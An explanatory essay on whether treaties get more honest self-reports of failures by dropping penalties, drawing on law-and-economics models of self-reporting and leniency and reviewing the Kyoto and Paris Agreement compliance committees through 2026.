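# Non-punitive treaty reporting and the incentive to disclose failures honestly

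## Why treaties ask states to report their own failures

Many international treaties rely on their member states, called parties, to report whether they are complying. Each party regularly reports on its own conduct to a treaty body, which may be a secretariat, a committee of experts or a meeting of all the parties. Sometimes these reports have to disclose a shortfall, which is any failure to do what the treaty requires, whether from incapacity, mistake or intent. A self-report is a party's own statement that it has fallen short.

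Governments have reasons to omit bad news from their reports, and scholars disagree about how to get them to disclose it. Some argue that states will report honestly only if they are not penalised for what they disclose. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, took that view when they made its compliance committee "non-adversarial and non-punitive". Supporters also often cite competition law, where authorities spare members of a price-fixing cartel who confess and fine the others heavily. Whether the argument holds matters most when the hidden activity is very valuable to those hiding it, as a secret weapons programme can be and advanced AI might be.

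### Why treaties rely on self-reports

A government usually knows more about its own conduct than its treaty partners do. It can count the chemicals its factories use, or find out how its police treat prisoners, far more easily than a foreign government can. Dai (2002), in *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes*, argues that monitoring is needed because a state that has signed may be able to shirk its duties while benefiting from the other parties' compliance, and those parties cannot see enough of its behaviour to be sure whether it is complying.

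Inspectors could narrow the gap, but states prefer cheaper sources of information where they can find them. In trade, the source is often an exporter who has lost sales and asks its government to file a complaint, but a prisoner tortured by his own country's police has no government to complain for him. Monitoring therefore varies between treaties. Dai notes that the organisation behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty carries out routine and special inspections, while most human rights bodies rarely do more than collect governments' own reports. She also warns against simply copying nuclear-style inspections into environmental treaties, because the states concerned may have no interest in allowing them.

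Sovereignty is the other obstacle. States write the rules for their own supervision, and many object to giving outsiders broad powers, so self-reporting is often the most supervision they will accept. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, describe this disagreement in the drafting of the Convention Against Torture in the early 1980s. Some governments wanted a committee with extensive jurisdiction, arguing that "self-policing by states has not been entirely successful", while others resisted.

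Reporting may still do some good. Creamer and Simmons used data on states' reports to the Committee Against Torture and found that the reporting process reduced the prevalence of torture and inhumane treatment. They attribute this to people inside the country who use the information to press for change. In *The Proof Is in the Process* (2019), they add that officials can absorb the treaty's norms through reporting, become more competent and develop domestic law. These findings concern conduct and don't establish how honest the reports are. Domestic pressure could itself give a government a reason to hide problems.

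### What a report-and-review cycle consists of

In a report-and-review system, parties report on themselves and experts or other parties examine the reports. The parties first agree on what a report must contain and when it is due. Each government then collects figures from its ministries, and often from private firms, and files its report. The secretariat checks who has filed and what is missing. Reviewers question the government and point out gaps or inconsistencies. If they find a shortfall, a committee or the full meeting of the parties decides how to respond, and the next report should show whether the government has acted.

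A review of this sort can catch missing tables, bad arithmetic and figures that clash with earlier ones. It is much less likely to reveal a factory or laboratory that the government has left out. To find such omissions, the parties need verification, which means checking compliance without relying on the state's word, for example by satellite or inspection.

### Three kinds of shortfall

A state may fail to meet a treaty obligation because it cannot comply, does not know it is failing, or has chosen to breach. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes give an example of each, though they do not classify them in quite this way.

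Some states fail to meet treaty obligations because they lack the ability, as happened under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The protocol requires parties to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that four years after the signing, only about half the members had fully done so. An expert group that the parties appointed recognised that most of the others were developing countries without the technical knowledge to gather the data. These states could not produce the report, so they could not use it to ask for help.

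Iraq's nuclear programme illustrates how a government may not know about its own failures to comply. Nuclear-capable states had agreed not to export sensitive technology to states without nuclear weapons, and they relied on national export controls to keep that promise. International inspectors later discovered that Iraq had used suppliers in the United States, West Germany and other countries. Chayes and Chayes present this as evidence of limited capacity even in the countries that were presumably most willing and able to control exports. To the extent that officials in Washington and Bonn had not noticed the sales, they could not have reported them, even if candour had been rewarded.

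The Soviet Union deliberately breached the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty when it built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the national territory and face outward, but this one stood some 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointed north-east across Siberia. For years Soviet officials maintained that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States had long known about the radar, and had repeatedly raised the issue and tied it to progress on further arms control, by the time Soviet officials acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar.

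Outsiders cannot always tell these cases apart. A government that deliberately breaches a treaty will usually plead incapacity or an ambiguous text, as the Soviet Union did with its space-tracking explanation. A ministry may also lack the staff to compile a report because its government gave the task low priority, which is partly incapacity and partly choice.

### The managerial and enforcement schools

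Chayes and Chayes, the best-known members of what their critics named the managerial school, assume that states generally tend to comply with treaties. Governments choose which treaties to join and shape the terms during long negotiations. Afterwards, following the agreed rule takes a bureaucracy less effort than recalculating the national interest each time, and officials generally accept that treaties bind them. When states do fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous language, limited capacity and the time that social and economic changes take. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They conclude that treaty bodies should rely mainly on settling disputes about meaning, giving technical and financial help, and making conduct visible so that other governments can demand explanations.

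The evidence for this is mostly a set of cases, including the missing CFC data. Chayes and Chayes also cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations by the political scientist Robert Keohane, who found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases in which the United States faced a serious question of whether to honour an inconvenient commitment. They acknowledge that nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically. They assume that states tend to comply because they find the assumption useful, and say that the rival assumption, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is also adopted for its usefulness. For the claim that deliberate breach is rare, they appeal to "a passing familiarity with foreign affairs". This is weak support for a theory of disclosure, because such familiarity would not reveal a successfully hidden breach.

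Some of Chayes and Chayes's own cases also involve threats. Japan joined a temporary moratorium on whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. It accepted a ban on ivory imports while facing hints of sanctions and the possible loss of the next treaty meeting, which it had offered to host. Chayes and Chayes allow coercion in egregious cases, so they and their critics disagree partly about how common such cases are and will be.

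The main reply came from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*. They belong to the enforcement school, which holds that demanding commitments need to be backed by penalties. They accept that compliance is generally good and enforcement is rare, but deny that this shows enforcement to be unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign and avoid those they expect to be broken, so compliance may be high because the
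 treaties require little. Interpreting a treaty's compliance record therefore requires knowing its depth, which they define as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In a model that illustrates the point, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement. Both gain from a joint cut, but each can temporarily gain more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. If the punishment for cheating is a return to high tariffs, two periods of it are enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut. The deepest cut that even a permanent punishment can sustain is about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs and interest rate assumed in the model, so the useful result is that deeper treaties need larger punishments. The violator must lose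 at least as much from the punishment as it could gain from the violation, whatever harm the violation did to others.

They first examine treaties with little enforcement and find that most asked for little. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at existing levels. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the early cuts in CFCs came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. In trade, by contrast, governments cut barriers more deeply when they created the World Trade Organization, and they strengthened enforcement at the same time. An injured member now receives authority to retaliate unless all members agree to refuse it.

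The two schools interpret one case differently. For decades, tanker captains ignored limits on discharging oily water at sea. In 1978 governments required new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes attribute this to a rule that port authorities could easily monitor. Downs and colleagues agree that visibility was critical, but point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that one day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Ease of monitoring and the available penalties changed together, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

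The naval treaty that the major powers concluded at Washington in the early 1920s bears more directly on honest reporting. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement of its kind and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent, and an Italian cruiser did the same. The United States, which had its own oversized ships, failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Ambiguous treaty terms and an inability to comply do not explain a false tonnage figure very well.

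The enforcement argument has weak points too. Its proponents call their measure of depth "quite crude", because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. They also set aside the large arms cuts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to around the end of the Cold War, because the Soviet political system was disappearing. That may be right, but those agreements had no enforcement provisions, so setting them aside removes the most important counterexamples.

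Some later scholars treat the two approaches as complementary. Forster and Huggins (2024), in *The Paris Agreement's facilitative approach*, conclude that parts of the Paris design help states meet their procedural duties, but that its weaknesses undermine progress towards the temperature goals and more ambitious national contributions. Dai observes that virtually any method of securing compliance, whether by help or by penalty, needs information about who is complying. Neither Chayes and Chayes nor Downs and colleagues focus mainly on whether states provide that information honestly.

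### The honest-disclosure argument

The case for non-punitive reporting combines some premises from the managerial school with others about how states decide whether to disclose their failures.

1. A state knows more about its own shortfalls than outsiders can find out at reasonable cost, so the treaty depends on its self-reports.
2. Most shortfalls come from incapacity, ambiguity or mistake, and few from a decision to breach.
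3. A state that expects a penalty for an admitted shortfall will omit it from the report or disguise it.
4. The penalty is the main cost of admitting a shortfall, so a state that no longer faces one has little reason to hide.
5. An honest report brings the state something it wants, such as money, advice or more time.
6. The parties give up little by dropping penalties, because they seldom impose them and penalties prevent few breaches.

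If all six hold, a treaty that attaches no penalty to shortfalls will get more honest reports and, through them, better compliance.

Some of the premises can hold even if others fail. The Montreal Protocol supports the claim about help, because it was the first treaty in which parties committed significant money to help developing countries pay for compliance. Krasnoyarsk counts against the claim that the penalty is the main harm a state risks by disclosing, because an early admission would have put the radar at risk. The reply from Downs and colleagues applies mostly to the last premise, because dropping penalties may do little harm in a shallow treaty but a great deal in a deep one.

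### No penalty for anyone, or no penalty for those who confess

A response to a state's shortfall is facilitative if it consists of advice, money or technical help. A system is non-punitive if it does not penalize a shortfall, whether the state reports it or someone else discovers it. A treaty can be facilitative without being non-punitive if it offers help first and reserves sanctions for states that refuse it. Leniency means reducing or removing the penalty for violators who confess, while those who stay silent face the full penalty. Amnesty is leniency that removes the penalty entirely.

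| Rule | Violator confesses | Violator stays silent and is found out |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty for all | Full penalty | Full penalty |
| Leniency | Reduced penalty or none | Full penalty |
| Amnesty | No penalty | Full penalty |
| Non-punitive | No penalty | No penalty |

Amnesties and non-punitive reporting both spare violators who confess, so people often confuse them, but they differ in how they treat violators who stay silent. An amnesty gives violators a reason to confess, because those who stay silent still risk a penalty. A non-punitive rule removes that risk for everyone, so any reason to confess has to come from elsewhere, such as the help on offer or an official's sense of duty. Confessions under a cartel leniency programme therefore support the premise that expected penalties discourage disclosure. They also count against the premise that the parties give up little by dropping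 penalties, because leniency matters only to a violator who fears the full penalty.

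## When confessing costs less than staying silent

A violator will confess if the penalty for confessing is smaller than the expected penalty for staying silent, given the chance of getting caught. Economists have worked out how much an authority must reduce the penalty to get violators to confess, and what it gains or loses by doing so. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), which grew out of a 1991 working paper, sets out the standard model. Arun Malik worked on the subject independently and published in 1993. All three wrote about people and firms under domestic law, so parts of their reasoning fail when the violator is a state and the authority is a treaty body.

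### The condition for confessing

The model starts with a firm that could gain something from a harmful act, such as dumping waste. The authority cannot see who has dumped waste, so it examines firms at random. It examines a silent violator with probability p and then imposes a penalty s. A violator who confesses pays r, and the authority does not examine it. Silence therefore costs ps on average, and a violator who cares only about average cost confesses if and only if

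r ≤ ps

Suppose the chance of detection, p, is 0.3 and the full penalty, s, is 100. The expected penalty for staying silent is then 30, so a violator will confess if the penalty for confessing is 25 but keep quiet if it is 40, even though 40 is less than half the full penalty. The reduction for confessing has to be at least s(1 − p), which is 70 here. If the chance of detection were only 0.1, it would have to be at least 90.

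Kaplow and Shavell suspect that many real schemes offer too small a reduction in penalties when violators have a good chance of escaping punishment. They also point out that the less evidence the authority already has, the larger the reduction should be.

A violator who dislikes risk will accept a guaranteed penalty somewhat above 30 to avoid the uncertainty, so r can be a little higher. But if inspections overlook half of all violations, the expected penalty for staying silent falls from 30 to 15, and r has to fall too. A government has little to fear from frequent inspections if each one would probably miss its secret laboratory.

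### Why confession need not weaken deterrence

Consider a hypothetical group of 1,000 firms, of which 200 would gain more than 30 by violating. Without self-reporting, the authority inspects 300 firms, catches about 60 of the 200 violators and collects 6,000 in penalties. If it instead accepts 30 from anyone who confesses, the same 200 firms violate, because violating still costs them 30 on average. They all confess and pay a total of 6,000. The authority then has to inspect only 30 per cent of the remaining 800 firms, or 240 firms instead of 300.

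The numbers are invented, but Kaplow and Shavell prove the general result. For any scheme that examines people without using self-reporting, they can construct one with self-reporting that leads to the same behaviour and has lower enforcement costs.

The saving depends on how the authority finds violations. Police at a roadside can watch every passing car, so if one driver confessed to speeding in advance, they still couldn't send any officers home. A treaty body that relied on satellites would be in much the same position, since a satellite costs the same to run however many states have confessed.

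The cost of imposing more penalties could use up the savings on inspection. In the example, the authority used to punish 60 firms heavily and now punishes 200 lightly. Malik's 1993 model includes this cost. In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, Heyes (2000) summarises the model as showing that self-reporting lets the authority audit firms less often but requires it to punish them more often, so the overall gain could be large, small or negative. This is a serious reservation for treaties. Chayes and Chayes complained that sanctions are costly and hard to organise, and a light sanction may take as much diplomacy as a heavy one.

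An authority can also set the penalty for confessing too low. If it sets r at 5 in the example, a firm can dump its waste, confess and pay 5, so every firm that gains between 5 and 30 from dumping will start to do it. Under a standing amnesty, with r = 0, the rule deters nobody who is willing to confess. A single amnesty that nobody foresaw would avoid this problem, because the violations would already have happened. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that the best value of r is ps, the highest that still produces confessions.

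Angelucci and Han model corporate crime, where an authority can deal separately with a firm and its employees. They find that offering employees who confess a penalty below the expected penalty for staying silent can increase deterrence, and that full amnesty for them is best when they are indifferent to risk. The offer makes the crime more tempting to each employee, but in their model the benefits outweigh this. A treaty body usually deals with a government as a single party, so the result would apply more naturally to protecting an official who reports his own ministry than to leniency for a government that reports itself.

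Another exception concerns violations that the firm can still repair. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a firm's pollution-control machine sometimes comes unplugged, by accident or on purpose. A firm that reports this has to plug the machine back in, which costs money. If the fine for the unplugged machine is high, firms keep quiet and more machines stay off, so a lower fine can mean less pollution. This is probably the best argument in the enforcement literature for leniency toward an admitted shortfall. Firms that fail to report must still face a larger penalty, because the difference between the two penalties gives them a reason to report.

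### Which violators stay silent

So far every violator has had the same chance of getting caught. Innes (2000) drops that assumption in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension* and finds that the best scheme does not induce everyone to confess. With a full penalty of 100 and a penalty for confessing of r = 30, a violator with a 50 per cent chance of getting caught will confess, while one with a 10 per cent chance will not. An authority could reach the second violator by cutting r to 10, but the first would then pay far less than the 50 they could expect to pay by staying silent.

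The violators who confess are therefore likely to be the ones the authority would have found most easily, so the number of confessions is a poor guide to how much is still hidden.

American experience is consistent with this. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for firms that audit themselves and disclose what they find. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) compares violations disclosed under this policy with those the agency detected through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically relatively minor, more likely to involve reporting failures and less likely to involve emissions. Firms may have been holding back their serious violations, or their audits may have been better at finding missing paperwork.

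Kaplow and Shavell add two reasons for silence besides a low chance of detection. Some violators underestimate the probability or size of the penalty. Others do not know that they have broken the rule, like a firm that uses a chemical without realising that it is regulated. Reducing the penalty will not lead such a firm to confess, because it thinks it has nothing to confess. In the 1991 version, they consider making false reports more costly, so that firms have a reason to find out whether they have broken the rule. They warn that the search for information could cost more than it saves.

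### What happens without a penalty

A non-punitive treaty sets the full penalty, s, at zero. The penalty for confessing, r, cannot sensibly exceed the full penalty, so it is also zero, and the condition for confessing becomes 0 ≤ 0. This holds with equality, so the violator neither gains nor loses by confessing. The violator tells the truth in the model only because Kaplow and Shavell adopt the usual convention that people are honest when they are indifferent.

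In practice a confession usually costs something even when no penalty follows. A minister may have to explain it to parliament, or foreign buyers may stop ordering the country's meat after it reports a disease. The state may also receive aid to fix the problem. We can add both to the inequality, with k for the private cost of reporting and a for the aid. This extension is an illustration and is not part of the published model. A state now confesses if and only if

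r + k − a ≤ ps

When there is no penalty, this reduces to k ≤ a, so the state reports only if the aid covers the whole private cost of reporting.

The table applies the inequality to a state with a 30 per cent chance of detection.

| Rule | s | r | k | a | Cost of confessing | Cost of silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leniency, no private cost | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Confesses |
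| Leniency with a private cost | 100 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 50 | 30 | Stays silent |
| Amnesty | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 30 | Confesses |
| Non-punitive, no aid | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Stays silent |
| Non-punitive with aid | 0 | 0 | 20 | 25 | −5 | 0 | Confesses |

The amnesty produces a confession without aid because the expected penalty for staying silent (30) exceeds the embarrassment of confessing (20). Without a penalty, the argument for honest disclosure holds only if the embarrassment, k, is very small or the aid, a, is large enough to offset it.

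Aid has its own drawback. In the last row, the state gains 5 by falling short and reporting it. If only this gain mattered, a state might fall short deliberately or claim a shortfall it did not have. Treaty bodies can limit the problem by giving help that is useful only for fixing the shortfall, such as training for the staff who compile the data. Nussim and Tabbach (2009) offer some theoretical support for this kind of help in *Deterrence and avoidance*, where they find that subsidising legal alternatives to a crime reduces both the crime and offenders' efforts to escape detection. In an environmental treaty, the equivalent would be paying for a factory to switch to a permitted chemical.

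A treaty without formal penalties may leave informal ones in place. Suppose a state loses 20 through embarrassment whether it confesses or someone else exposes it. Its average loss from silence is now 6, and aid of 14 is enough to produce a confession. If other governments react much more angrily to a cover-up, so that the loss from exposure is 80, the average loss from silence rises to 24 and the state will confess without any aid. The treaty would then work roughly like a leniency programme, with diplomatic anger in place of the fine. It would also need some means of exposing states that hide their shortfalls, because the threat of anger deters nobody if p is zero.

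Some violators report even when they have no material reason to. Heyes notes that statistical estimates of how firms report typically still predict some reporting when all the enforcement variables are set to zero. He also cites the economist Bruno Frey's argument that coercion can make people less willing to do what they would have done voluntarily. Both points support the managerial school. If many officials are honest by habit or conviction, a non-punitive treaty will get more reports than the inequality predicts, and threats might reduce the number. It is uncertain how far this applies to governments, because the evidence Heyes describes comes from firms and their managers.

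### What violators spend on hiding

The basic model treats the chance of detection as fixed, but violators can usually lower it by spending money. Suppose a firm can spend 10 on concealment to reduce its chance of getting caught from 0.3 to 0.1. If the penalty is 40, concealment cuts the expected penalty from 12 to 4, which doesn't justify spending 10. If the penalty is 100, concealment cuts the expected penalty from 30 to 10, so the firm will hide the violation. Raising the penalty from 40 to 100 therefore increases the firm's expected cost of violating from 12 to 20, including the 10 spent on concealment, but it also lowers the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.1.

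Heyes gives examples of such spending. A factory can build clean, unused areas so that an inspector taking samples is less likely to hit the illegal outlet. It can also buy the surrounding land, because American inspectors have to start outside the perimeter fence and their sensors may work less well at a distance. In his own model, more frequent inspections or stiffer penalties push firms towards plants that are harder to inspect, and can make pollution worse. More thorough inspections push firms towards plants that are easier to inspect.

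Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, similarly finds that when offenders can pay to avoid detection, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one. Nussim and Tabbach show that heavier punishment can increase crime when offenders can hide. These theoretical results hold under particular conditions and do not show how often real penalties backfire.

Sanchirico argues in *Detection Avoidance* that punishing offenders for hiding their offences works poorly because it gives them conflicting incentives. A law against destroying records gives an offender a reason to keep them, but if he destroys them anyway, he has a second offence to conceal. Nussim (2008) finds that punishing avoidance after the event may increase both avoidance and crime, whereas regulating the means of avoidance in advance, for example by taxing them, reduces both where it is feasible.

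Leniency instead removes the firm's reason to hide. In the example with a penalty of 100, the firm that hides spends 10 on concealment and expects to pay another 10 in penalties. If the authority accepts 20 for a confession, the firm does no worse by confessing. Violating still costs it 20, so deterrence is no weaker, and nobody wastes 10 on dummy buildings. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) identifies this saving as an advantage of self-reporting that earlier work had missed. Innes adds that the authority can sometimes deter violations with less enforcement effort, because violators who report do not hide.

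Supporters of non-punitive treaties are right that sanctions invite concealment. But a treaty need not abandon sanctions, because leniency for parties that confess can remove the need to hide violations while still deterring them.

### Where treaties depart from the model

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the harmful act is finished by the time the violator decides whether to confess. A firm that has already dumped its waste keeps whatever it saved by doing so, and loses only r by confessing. Many treaty breaches are still under way when the state makes that decision. A state that admits to a secret weapons programme may have to shut it down, and would then also lose V, the value of continuing.

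The model also assumes that the authority can bind itself to the reduced penalty. A treaty body may find this hard, because its members can change their minds or punish the confessing state outside the treaty.

The authority also has to keep inspecting. If the scheme works perfectly, every violator confesses and everyone who stays silent is innocent, so the 240 inspections in the earlier example would find nothing, year after year. Governments pay for inspections and dislike receiving them, so they would be tempted to cut the number. If they cut it by two-thirds, the expected loss from staying silent would fall from 30 to 10, and violators would no longer accept a loss of 30 to confess.

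Finally, someone has to be able to collect s. Kaplow and Shavell assume that imposing the penalty costs society nothing and that only the violator's wealth limits its size. Even domestic regulators face tighter limits than that, and Heyes lists legal caps on fines, political resistance to severe ones, and large companies that put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets. A treaty body has a harder task when it tries to penalise a powerful state. If a state thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of detection, but only a 20 per cent chance that the other parties would then impose a penalty of 100, its expected penalty for staying silent is only 6. The treaty would have to reduce r to 6 or less to get a confession, and a penalty that low would hardly deter anyone.

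Authorities with weak penalties can get more compliance from them by making future treatment depend on past conduct. Heyes describes a model by Winston Harrington in which a regulator sorts firms by the result of their last inspection. Firms that passed face no penalty if the next inspection finds a violation, but they move into a second group, where another violation brings the maximum penalty. Firms in the second group comply to avoid that penalty and return to the first, so the regulator can get a good deal of compliance without ever imposing a fine. A treaty body could do something similar by forgiving a first admitted shortfall and watching the state more closely afterwards. The other parties would still have to be able and willing to penalize a second shortfall.

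## Report and review under the Paris Agreement

The negotiators who made the Paris Agreement non-punitive had already seen how the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty, worked with a body that could penalise governments. Canada withdrew from the protocol when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

### Kyoto's penalties and Canada's exit

Under the Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, industrialised countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012. Each country's limit was a number of tradable allowances, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. At the end of the period, a country had to hold enough allowances to cover its emissions.

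The protocol's compliance committee had a facilitative branch, which gave advice, and an enforcement branch. If a country's emissions accounts did not meet the protocol's standards, the enforcement branch could suspend it from trading. If a country exceeded its emissions limit, the branch would deduct 1.3 times the excess from its allowances for the next period, require a plan for returning to compliance, and bar it from selling allowances.

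The deduction was a weak threat. Governments negotiated their own limits for each period, so a country that expected a deduction could hold out for a higher limit or refuse to accept one. It could also leave the protocol on a year's notice.

Between 2007 and 2012 the enforcement branch took up cases against Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania and Slovakia. Each case began with a report by expert reviewers. The cases concerned emissions accounts and allowance registries (electronic ledgers), and none concerned a country that had emitted too much. Greece lost its right to trade in April 2008 because its system for compiling emissions data fell below the standard, and regained it that November after repairing the system. The branch dropped the case about Canada's registry because Canada had a working one by the time of the hearing.

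Canada's larger problem was its emissions, which were about 17 per cent above the 1990 level when it had promised to cut them to 6 per cent below. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw, and estimated that buying enough allowances to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the commitment period ended.

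Canada's withdrawal is poor evidence that penalties cause concealment, because Canada concealed nothing. It published inventories every year that showed how far it was from the target, and its ministers openly said they would miss it. The penalty was also not the main cost of staying, since Kent's figure was the price of complying. Canada had already refused to accept a limit for the next period, so it would have had no allowances from which to deduct the 30 per cent. It could therefore have stayed and missed the target with little harm except to its reputation.

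Canada's case suggests that a state facing a demanding obligation may leave when leaving has few consequences. Japan and Russia went less far, staying in the Kyoto Protocol but not accepting limits for its second period. But removing penalties does not prevent exit. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, although it never faced a penalty under the agreement.

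Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period*, found that all the countries that stayed in Kyoto met their limits, some by buying allowances. The enforcement branch therefore did not have to impose the 30 per cent deduction for that period. Compliance was easy for Russia, Ukraine and many others because the collapse of industry after 1990 had left them with far more allowances than they needed.

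It is harder to say whether the threat of suspension made any government falsify its accounts. Most emissions come from burning fuel, and reviewers can compare the emissions accounts with fuel figures that governments already collect for taxation and energy planning. A large false entry would therefore have been risky with or without a penalty. Methane from leaks and landfills is easier to understate, but a government that did this without being caught would not appear in the enforcement branch's case list.

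### What the negotiators agreed

Before the Paris conference, governments disagreed about whether the new treaty should have a compliance body. Bolivia proposed an international climate justice tribunal. Some developing countries wanted an enforcement branch for rich countries and a facilitative one for poor countries. Other governments wanted no provision on compliance. Article 15 established a single expert committee for all countries, which must be facilitative and non-punitive and must consider each country's capabilities. Article 13, which covers reporting, uses similar language and adds that reviews must be "non-intrusive" and respect national sovereignty.

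The managerial school's belief that states mostly fall short because they lack capacity supports this non-punitive design. Another argument, unrelated to honesty, is that each country writes its own climate plan, or nationally determined contribution, under Paris, so a government that expected a penalty for missing its target could set a lower one. The agreement also does not make reaching the target a legal duty. A country must submit a plan and pursue measures aimed at fulfilling it, but it has not necessarily breached the treaty if its emissions end up higher than planned.

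In December 2018, at Katowice in Poland, governments adopted a detailed rulebook that included rules on who could bring a case to the new committee. Under Kyoto, expert reviewers could do so by raising a problem in their report, and one party could also bring a case against another. The Paris rulebook allows neither, even if reviewers find serious gaps in a government's report or one government suspects another of understating its emissions. The loss of the expert route is important because expert reviewers had started every case that Kyoto's enforcement branch heard.

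Delegations that wanted the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee (PAICC) to be able to act on its own initiative secured a more limited power. The committee automatically opens a case when a required document is missing, but it needs the government's permission to discuss a document that exists but is badly deficient. The committee must review these rules and propose changes for the parties to adopt in November 2027, according to PAICC's *Report on the 16th meeting* (2026).

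### From the biennial report to the committee

Every two years each party files a biennial transparency report, except that the least developed countries and small island states may file when they choose. The first reports were due on 31 December 2024. Each report must contain an inventory of the country's emissions and the information needed to track progress on its climate plan. Developed countries must also report the money, technology and training they have given to other countries.

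Developing countries that lack the capacity to meet some reporting rules in full can apply a less demanding version. They have to say which rule they cannot meet, what they lack and when they expect to meet it. The easier requirement is a small reward for admitting a weakness. However, reviewers are not allowed to question whether a government really lacks the capacity, so a government that pretends to lack it gets the same reward.

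A team of experts then reviews the report against the reporting guidelines, questions the government, lets it comment on a draft of the review and publishes recommendations. The experts are not allowed to judge whether the country's plan is ambitious enough.

The next step is peer questioning, which the agreement calls the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. Other governments send written questions, and the country then answers further questions at a working session during a UN climate meeting. Participation is mandatory, even for a country that is more than a year late with its report.

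The committee has 12 members, two from each of the five UN regional groups and one each from the small island states and the least developed countries. C2ES, an American climate policy organisation, lists four ways the committee can take up an issue.

| Trigger | What starts it | Is the party's consent needed? | What the committee can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-referral | The party's own written submission | The party starts the case itself | Its compliance with any provision |
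| Missing document or absence | No climate plan, no mandatory report, or failure to take part in peer questioning | No | The absence, but not the content of what the party has filed |
| Significant and persistent inconsistencies | Recommendations in the expert reviews | Yes | Where the party's report departs from the guidelines |
| Systemic issues | A difficulty that several parties share | No | The shared difficulty, but no individual party's compliance |

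The consent rule weakens the third trigger where it would be most useful. A government that has made an honest mistake in its report has little reason to refuse and may welcome the help, but one that has deliberately left out a source of emissions can refuse without penalty. The committee would probably not know about the omission anyway, because it is likely to miss anything the expert reviewers overlooked. PAICC's *Provisional Agenda and Annotations* (2026) explains that the committee identifies inconsistencies from the expert reviews, the government's written comments on them and, where needed, its contacts with the lead reviewers.

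When a case is open, the committee can talk to the government about its difficulties, put it in touch with bodies that provide money or training, and recommend an action plan. If a document is missing, the committee can also issue a finding of fact. It cannot impose sanctions.

### Whether any party has referred itself

Self-referral is the part of the Paris procedure closest to an admission of fault. It lets a government report its own breach of any provision to the committee, including provisions the committee cannot examine on its own initiative. If removing penalties were enough to make states disclose their failures honestly, at least a few should have used it.

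There is no sign that any country has referred itself to the committee. No self-referral appears in PAICC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025), which covers September 2024 to October 2025, or in its reports on the meetings of March and July 2026. Every case these documents describe with an individual country began when the committee noticed a missing plan or report. A few governments asked to meet the committee, but only after it had written to them. A country could still have referred itself in the committee's first years, before September 2024.

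The inequality from the enforcement model offers a likely explanation. Without penalties, a state gains from reporting itself only if the aid, a, exceeds the private cost, k. The committee has no aid of its own to give. It held its consultations by video because it had no money to meet in person, and much of its help consists of directing governments to other bodies. It has also compiled a guide to the resources available for preparing plans and reports. A government can get that help without referring itself if it misses a deadline and replies to the committee's letter.

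An absence of self-referrals could also mean that no government had any failures to report. That seems unlikely when most parties were missing a deadline, but those failures were already public, so referring them would have given the committee no new information.

### Late plans and missing reports

New climate plans, with targets for 2035, were due on 10 February 2025. At its April meeting, the committee found that 171 parties had not submitted a plan and that 37 lacked at least one mandatory report. Thirty of those 37 parties had filed no emissions inventory, and 33 had not provided the information needed to track progress on their plans. Two developed countries had not reported the support they gave. The committee opened 208 cases, one for each missing plan and one for each party with a report outstanding. UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026),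 a summary by the secretariat, calls this an unprecedented caseload.

The committee's figures improved at every later meeting.

| Committee meeting | Parties without a new climate plan | Parties lacking a mandatory report |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 171 | 37 |
| July 2025 | 163 | 33 |
| October 2025 | 130 | 28 |
| March 2026 | 55 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 45 | 14 |

The July 2026 figures come from PAICC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). The number of missing plans kept falling after that. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate conference, puts the number of parties with new plans at 167, which would leave 27 of the 194 without one.

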